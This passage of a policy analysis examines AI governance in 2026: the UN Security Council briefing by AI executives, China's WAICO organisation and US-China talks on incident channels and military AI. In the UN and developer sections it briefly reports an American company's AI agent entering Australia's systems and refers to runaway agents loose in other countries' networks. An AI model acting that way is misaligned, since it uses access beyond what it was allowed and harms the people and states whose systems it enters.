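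ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the executives as pleading with the UN to control the technology they created. Their requests were more modest. None of the three is reported to have asked for a UN regulator or an order to slow down, although Amodei and Altman had both supported slowing down earlier in September. They may have thought the Council would never agree. Barrot, the minister chairing the meeting, came closer to Amodei and Altman's earlier position than they did. He said that AI's abilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control them, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

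All four speakers wanted some system for disclosing AI incidents. Their agreement is significant because they were a scientist who distrusts the companies, two rival developers, and the victim of an attack.

### The Chinese companies that did not speak

For a day or two, a Chinese developer seemed likely to take part. On 22 September, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would brief the Council alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. On the evening of the meeting, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, named both DeepSeek and Moonshot as expected speakers and quoted Chinese experts who welcomed the companies' growing role.

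The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that a French official had already given a different list on 22 September: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue. Xinhua names the same four as the invited speakers. So no one from a Chinese AI company briefed the Council.

Nobody has publicly explained what happened. The reports of an invitation may have been wrong, the companies may have declined, or officials in Beijing may have stopped them. The reported limits on foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff do not fully explain it, because Amodei and Delangue did not travel either. Beijing seems unlikely to have objected to the idea from the start, since a state newspaper celebrated it on the day.

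The absence fits an older pattern. Only diplomats and scientists with state posts have spoken for Chinese AI in the Council. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the outside speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, from a Chinese state academy, according to China Daily (2023). In December 2024 the Council heard from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, but from no expert from a Chinese institution.

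### Washington's answer

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, spoke for the United States. He said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. The Center on International Cooperation reports that he also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology.

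This had been the administration's position for at least a year. At the Council's meeting in September 2025, Kratsios had said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration had given some of its reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, where it complained that the UN and other international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of these bodies' work on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

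The last complaint has some basis, since Chinese firms have been active in technical standards bodies. But it is a poor argument for staying away, because Chinese companies on a committee will have more influence over the result if the Americans leave.

The position is more the Trump administration's than the country's. Under Biden, the United States wrote the March 2024 resolution and convened the Council's meeting that December, using the UN both times to spread American ideas about AI. Trump's officials see the UN mainly as a place where others might restrain American companies.

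One notable exception came in September 2025, when Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI system for verifying compliance. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. The treaty has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a plan for inspections in 2001, so this was a change in US policy if he meant it. The proposal is also close to the first item on Amodei's list, though Amodei wanted to stop people from using AI to break the treaty.

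Other American allies took the executives' side. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said of their warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, but it has no veto and no power to bind anyone either.

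### Beijing's answer

According to Xinhua's Chinese summary of the speech, Fu Cong called for a global framework "at an early date", with the UN as the main channel and a stronger voice for developing countries. He said every country has the right to choose its AI technology, products and services according to its needs and the market. He criticised exclusive "small circles" and pressure on countries to take sides, which he said would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible. He added that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

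On risk, Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for firm action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He divided the risks into "inherent and derivative" ones, as Xi had in July. The term "derivative" comes from China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Fu was thus using Chinese specialists' wording at the Security Council, although no specialist was there to explain it.

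These views have changed little since October 2023, when Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025), Fu summed up its principle as governance that all countries discuss and promote, with benefits that all share. China also leads a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal club of countries interested in AI training and equipment for poorer states. Ma told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

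Fu returned to the subject in the Council on 24 November 2026, again calling the UN the main channel, this time for governing technology in general. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", putting up technological barriers, and using a lead in technology to interfere in other countries' affairs. He named no country, but the United States restricts chip sales to China on national security grounds.

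Beijing can support the UN while insisting on sovereignty because the UN is an organisation of sovereign states in which governments do the negotiating. China can also gather votes there from countries that want cheap models and training. A UN framework on Chinese terms would coordinate national rules and include criticism of export controls, but would probably leave each government in charge of the laboratories on its territory. Russia's deputy ambassador was more explicit, arguing that states should decide at national level how to keep humans in control of AI and that any dialogue must be between governments.

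The political scientist Elif Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, calls China's approach globalist in rhetoric but designed to win legitimacy abroad for state-led control. She wrongly dates the Initiative to July 2025, nearly two years after its launch, but her judgement is fair. It doesn't follow, however, that the policy is insincere. A government can want prestige, customers for its open-source models and fewer AI accidents at the same time, and the UN is a reasonable place to pursue all three.

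The speakers' disagreements only partly followed national lines. Fu and Delangue both promoted open-source AI, which Amodei's company does not release. Altman and Amodei asked for international standards, which their government's representative then declined to support. Reuters describes the two powers as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left mostly to the market. That description fits the governments, but the American developers in the room favored guardrails.

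### Whether the UN can reconcile the two positions

Washington mostly objects to the forum itself. It was ready to discuss AI incidents directly with Beijing weeks before and after the meeting, and CAISI already tests frontier models in the United States. Beijing accepts the forum but would probably resist rules that let foreigners examine what happens inside a Chinese laboratory. A UN agreement has to overcome both objections. Inspections run by the UN, for example, would be a problem for both governments. A change that eases one objection may also make the other worse.

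The requests of 23 September differ a good deal in how far they run into these objections:

| Request to the Council | Who made it | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | Trump offered in 2025 to lead on enforcing the existing treaty | Fu wants firm action against misuse by terrorists and criminals |
| System for disclosing AI incidents | All four speakers | Open to a direct channel with China; against a new global structure | Fu wants cross-border cooperation on emergencies |
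| Common tests for frontier models | Altman, Amodei | Voluntary testing at home; no support for a UN role | Fu wants countries to coordinate technical standards |
| Verification of states' commitments | Amodei | No known offer beyond biological weapons | No known offer |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | Trump's June order disclaims compulsory licences | Compulsory filing for public chatbots at home |
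| Sharing of agents' full records | Delangue | No known position | No known position |

The first two look achievable. Neither country wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and both have reason to fear each other's runaway agents. A shared definition of an AI incident would need no inspectors and would not slow anyone down. The Panel could draft one, and governments could use it even in talks held elsewhere. Verification is the hardest, because each country would have to show its rival how good its best models are.

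The US and Chinese governments now rely on different people to tell them how dangerous AI is, and each suspects the other's experts of serving national interests. Supporters of a UN role can first argue that a panel with two Americans, two Chinese and 36 others could give both governments a common set of facts. But agreeing on the facts does not ensure agreement on policy. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, even though the UN's climate panel has been reporting for more than three decades.

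The argument from legitimacy seems better, because only the UN gives every country a seat. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Most of those countries will use or suffer from models that American and Chinese companies build. Even Australia, a rich American ally, learned only afterwards that an American company's AI agent had entered its systems. A deal between Washington and Beijing could protect the two of them and leave everyone else to rely on their goodwill.

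Including everyone slows the UN down. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote after the 2025 meeting that many of the UN's procedures date from an era of telegrams. The Panel's quick brief on the Hugging Face attack suggests that slowness is more of a problem for making decisions than for providing evidence. A treaty would take years, so if Amodei's September forecast of six to twelve months is even roughly right, the UN will not finish negotiating one in time.

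Enforcement and access are more serious weaknesses. The General Assembly cannot compel anyone, and the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council. The UN also knows less about frontier models than some private groups do. METR's staff inside Anthropic, for example, can see far more than the Panel, which works from published research. No Chinese developer is known to have offered outsiders comparable access. An agreement on common tests would be of little use unless independent evaluators could run them in both countries.

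The unequal standing of developers is another difficulty. In September the Council heard from several Americans, who disagreed with one another and with their president, and from one Chinese diplomat. Its members learned that OpenAI and Anthropic would accept common tests, but not whether DeepSeek or Moonshot would, or what they would lose by doing so.

Fu's government, however, can make Chinese companies comply with what it signs. Altman and Amodei can promise only their own companies' cooperation and cannot commit the United States. The Council did not hear from Chinese engineers or get a different answer from Kratsios, and it needed both if the aim is an agreement that developers will follow.

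The UN therefore seems unable to settle who should govern frontier AI, at least while Trump is president. It could still help with narrower things, mainly a common vocabulary for incidents, a public record of the evidence and perhaps a rule on biological weapons. If Washington and Beijing reach an agreement, other countries could also join it through the UN. The Center on International Cooperation similarly describes the UN's new processes as a place where coalitions of states and the American-Chinese talks might eventually meet.

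### Who held the power

Governments proposed nearly everything that the UN did on AI. The United States and China wrote one resolution each, Guterres's advisers designed the Panel and the Dialogue, and France called the September meeting. Some of those advisers were company employees, so they took part in the design, but the published record does not show which parts came from them.

No single country could block the Assembly's measures, and the American vote against the Panel's members did not stop their appointment. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed a binding decision on AI, but nobody put one to a vote.

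The executives did not get the Council to change policy. Even the White House accord, signed six days later, created no duty to report incidents to any government or the UN. Their appeal may have had some influence in London, where Miliband adopted much of their argument for the G20, but the government there was already sympathetic and has no frontier developer as large as the executives' companies to regulate.

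Altman and Amodei publicly contradicted their own government, and there is no sign that they suffered for it. The two American scientists on the Panel are not known to have suffered either. The Chinese developers cannot be compared with them, because DeepSeek and Moonshot said nothing in the chamber and outsiders cannot tell whether their views differed from their ambassador's speech.

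## Outside the United Nations: China's AI organization and direct talks with Washington

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. By early August, 37 countries had joined, but neither the United States nor any European Union member had. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI directly since 2024. Those talks include the two governments that matter most, but their clearest written result is still one sentence from 2024 about keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

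### The founding of WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Many delegates came from developing countries, and Li warned them of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. He said little about how the organisation would work. Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.

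On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, joined within weeks, but India has not joined.

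The fullest description of the agreement is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards. It cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half the world's land and people. That looks generous, since the members have roughly 40 percent of the world's population, with more than two-fifths of those people in China. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that a Chinese official privately told the think tank that Beijing plans a large expansion of the membership.

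### What WAICO can do

Any state may join WAICO. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit states or other intergovernmental organisations as observers. In August the members were still deciding who would lead WAICO.

The agreement gives WAICO three priorities: training people and helping developing countries get access to AI, matching countries that need the technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards. Nobody has described a power to inspect models or bind governments, and slowing AI development is not on the agenda.

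Companies can't be members or observers of WAICO because they are neither states nor intergovernmental organisations, though they could presumably join a national delegation or a working group. This is a little odd, since WAICO wants to match buyers with suppliers, and the suppliers will mostly be companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Moonshot. They may profit from WAICO without having any formal say in it.

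WAICO is outside the UN system, although its founding agreement follows the UN Charter and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres calls WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative that Xi announced in 2023. China insists that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, so it needs a reason to build another. Two months before the signing, Arindrajit Basu (2026) predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing would use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly governments and then take those positions to the UN. That seems likely. WAICO's 37 members make up almost a fifth of the General Assembly, though nothing obliges them to vote together.

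### Whose interests it serves

Beijing presents WAICO as a way to meet the needs of poorer countries. Xi promised to help them avoid a "new historical injustice in AI" and offered cooperation centres, an AI system for weather warnings and 5,000 training places over five years, a small number for dozens of countries. Veronika Blablová, one of three specialists in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far mostly groups together work China was already doing with individual governments.

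The models are probably a bigger attraction than the training. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the conference, and Chatham House reports that by August only two Claude models ranked above it on one index of AI performance. Anyone can download Kimi K3, adapt it and run it for much less than the leading American models cost.

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Audrye Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute argue in detail that China's AI diplomacy serves its own power. They wrote before WAICO existed and don't mention it, but much of their argument applies to it. They expect China's rules on training data and chatbots' answers to spread through international standards bodies, agreements with other governments and the sale of infrastructure. Since 2017, Chinese state and private firms have made investments or won contracts worth more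 than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries.

If a country copied China's rules, Chinese models would already comply. An American developer would have to build a separate version, censor its answers or leave the market, as Google left mainland China in 2010.

Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is weak on whether other countries will copy China's test for training data, because they name none that has adopted it. Their closest examples are joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and a plan to translate Chinese standards for Southeast Asia. The $22 billion shows that many governments depend on Chinese equipment, but not that they have adopted Chinese censorship. They also cite Apple and Meta, which held back AI products in Europe because of European rules, but that example mainly shows that American companies can have this problem without China's involvement.

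They are more persuasive about the models themselves. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 4 June 1989, and a political slant remains even when researchers download a model and remove its basic filters. A country that adopts these models can therefore import some of the censorship without changing its laws.

In a related argument about WAICO in the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 says that an organisation that trains officials and brings governments together can gradually change what they regard as normal practice. He concedes that China's bid for leadership is still "more aspirational than impactful".

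Developing countries have their own reasons to join. Basu wrote in May that they had not backed China's proposed institution, but that was no longer true after the July signatures. Basu also observed that governments use Chinese products selectively while dealing with Europe and the United States. They can still do this after signing the agreement. Blablová thinks sudden changes by Washington, such as the June restriction on Anthropic's models, may also help China by making it look like the more predictable partner.

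China may not be very predictable either. According to Chatham House, officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. A ban would make WAICO much less attractive. The economist Alicia García Herrero, also writing for CEIAS, sees a commercial problem too, because companies that give their models away and compete fiercely on price make very little money from them.

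I don't think these interests exclude one another. WAICO can win China customers and votes while giving its members technology they want.

WAICO can do much less about the dispute between Washington and Beijing. The United States is not a member, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Wong and Fedasiuk criticise the administration for scorning such bodies and want the United States to compete inside them. Even if the administration took their advice, WAICO would need a new mandate before it could deal with the dangers of frontier models.

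### The direct talks, 2024–2026

American and Chinese leaders or officials have held five main meetings on AI or with AI on the agenda. Their accounts matched closely only once:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form of any commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Views exchanged on AI risks; concern about Chinese misuse | Views exchanged; objection to American restrictions | None |
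| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Both governments' written summaries |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No matching statement in the weeks after the summit | New AI dialogue a formal result of the summit | Chinese written summary |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue, incident channel and the term "super intelligence" | No immediate comment on the White House statements; Xi spoke of human control | White House written statement |
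| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI should stay "always under human control" | Oral on military decisions |

Diplomats and White House staff ran the Geneva meeting. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American side with a State Department envoy, later joined Anthropic. The Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. Asia Society argues that the talks did not survive the change of president because neither side had put them under an institution that understood frontier models and had power over them. That may be part of the reason, but Trump was discarding much of Biden's AI policy in early 2025 and might well have dropped the talks whoever had run them.

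The Lima statement is short and clear, and Joe Biden and Xi both endorsed it, but it required little of either country. The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither country gave the other any way to check. The statement covers those decisions but leaves out the systems that warn of an attack, where a mistake by an AI could badly mislead the people deciding.

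Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Four months later, at their summit in Washington, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements. Its silence doesn't mean it disagreed, but it left outsiders with only the US government's description of the deal. It isn't clear whether the dialogue met on time.

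The Shenzhen agreement is the hardest to assess. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). The agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" and gave no details.

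Bessent's wording is vague. A person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved", and nobody has defined a "major" action. As treasury secretary, Bessent also doesn't command the armed forces, although he leads the trade negotiations that the AI dialogue grew out of.

In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Nine months later the administration said it had agreed to something similar with Xi. The two positions are just about compatible, since the Pentagon's stated objection was to a supplier setting the terms, but Amodei could fairly ask why such a limit was acceptable from a rival power and not from his company.

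### Agreement on paper

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries' documents already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and marked 430 passages, which they sorted by the risk or policy each discussed.

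They then graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" meant there were also important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two authors made each judgement separately, then talked through their disagreements. They did not calculate how often they agreed, so it's hard to know how much the grades depend on who assigned them.

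The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users who get too little information about them. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, experts and other groups. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, bias and cybersecurity, and on testing, outside audits, watermarks and licensing or registration. It was weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments, disclosure of information and controls on data and computing power.

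This is less encouraging than it sounds, because almost everyone wants AI to be reliable. Agreement across the documents was weakest on several measures that would burden companies or affect the dispute over chips.

Agreement on a word can also hide a disagreement about what to do. For example, both countries want to test models for chemical dangers. But a Chinese government research institute listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while Biden's officials wanted to know how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than an internet search would. A model that refuses to name a chemical could pass the first kind of test but still fail the second if it gave useful help with a harmless-looking step.

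The American documents are now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order. The analysis was finished before Trump revoked that order, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The revocation removed the reporting duty that had most resembled Chinese registration. Meanwhile, the official Chinese safety frameworks published since September 2024 discuss weapons and loss of control at much greater length than before. I would expect a repeat of the study today to find more agreement about the dangers and less about compulsory rules.

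Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for national security risks and ways to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals, such as preventing the theft of model weights. The second recommendation conflicts with China's support for open models, because there is little point in protecting weights from theft when anyone can download them, as with Kimi K3.

### The expertise-authority gap

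If the two governments agreed that nobody should release a model that helps people make a biological weapon, they would need a common test, a score that counts as dangerous, someone in each country to run the test and someone who could stop the release. Asia Society argues that neither government has a single body able to do all this because of the expertise-authority gap.

| Task | United States | China |
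|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear security agency; the NSA for hacking | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and institutes under ministries |
| Stopping a release | No agency with a general power; Commerce used export controls in June 2026 | CAC, for chatbots open to the public |
| Negotiating | Treasury, with the State Department and White House staff | Foreign ministry and commerce ministry |
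| Access to the top leader | Bessent | Cai Qi, who helps to oversee the CAC |

The United States and China also lack matching bodies for direct talks. CAISI tests models itself, but CnAISDA, its nearest Chinese equivalent, does not. The Americans could work with a CnAISDA member that does run tests, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the laboratory can't make commitments for the CAC.

CAISI lost two directors in four months, and in June it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing its evaluations while officials carried out Trump's executive order. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether its promises would last.

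Distrust makes the technical work harder. Chinese researchers say they can't judge a model's safety without access to it, and Washington can easily take this as an attempt to obtain American technology. Chinese officials see American companies working closely with the security agencies and suspect that any joint test would serve the Pentagon.

Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a loose set of arrangements, with technical exchanges, political supervision and narrow agreements on a few risks. It suggests starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. Biology makes sense because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Cybersecurity is a stranger choice because, as Asia Society notes, Chinese hackers have targeted American infrastructure and each side would be discussing weapons it may want to use on the other.

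The gap is real, but I think the paper overstates its importance. A single letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, got two of the world's strongest models switched off, and the CAC routinely refuses to approve chatbots. Both governments can stop a release when they want to. They have used those powers to control exports and political speech, but have not decided to use them for a shared safety rule. Better institutions would help an agreement last, as Asia Society says, but they would not make the two governments want one.

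### How developers could take part

Small teams inside the leading companies know the most about how frontier models behave, so Asia Society wants any agreement to include a way for them to advise both governments. The American teams could do this through CAISI or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In a useful precedent, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. They and Anthropic built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and Anthropic is sharing the method with other developers through the Forum. The parts of this work that are not secret might be worth offering to China.

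American developers would disagree with one another. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, for instance, while Jensen Huang wants Nvidia to sell to China. Showing a model to Chinese testers might also require a licence, given how broadly Commerce applied the export rules in June.

Chinese developers could contribute through CnAISDA, which seems to have good relations with them, or through the standards committee where DeepSeek and Alibaba have already helped write safety tests. They would probably attend as part of an official delegation. Beijing could easily waive the reported limits on researchers' travel, but it would be harder to get frank answers from engineers sitting beside the officials who approve their companies' products.

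The incident channel depends most on developers, because a government can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. OpenAI's late warning to Australia shows the problem, and the White House accord did nothing to fix it. California usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long when an agent is loose in another country's network. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so Beijing may well hear of an accident sooner, though it might not tell Washington.

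### Who controlled each route

China proposed WAICO and was the only country that could have stopped it, since the other founders could only have declined to join. No company is known to have changed the text of the agreement, but because the negotiations were private, this is weak evidence that none tried. No country is known to have been penalized for staying out.

The two presidents control the direct talks, and either can end them by refusing to meet. Developers may have had some effect on the incident channel, but it was probably already planned when Altman asked the UN Security Council for secure ways to share warnings on 23 September. The White House announced the channel with China two days later, and officials usually settle such arrangements well before a summit. Beijing had already announced the AI dialogue in May.

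Neither government is known to have punished anyone in the industry for opposing WAICO or the talks. In the United States, Amodei has openly argued for denying chips to China while his government negotiates with it. No head of a Chinese AI company is known to have publicly criticised WAICO or the talks. If Beijing does restrict downloads of Chinese models, companies such as Alibaba and Zhipu will have a strong commercial reason to object, and outsiders may learn more about how freely they can do so.
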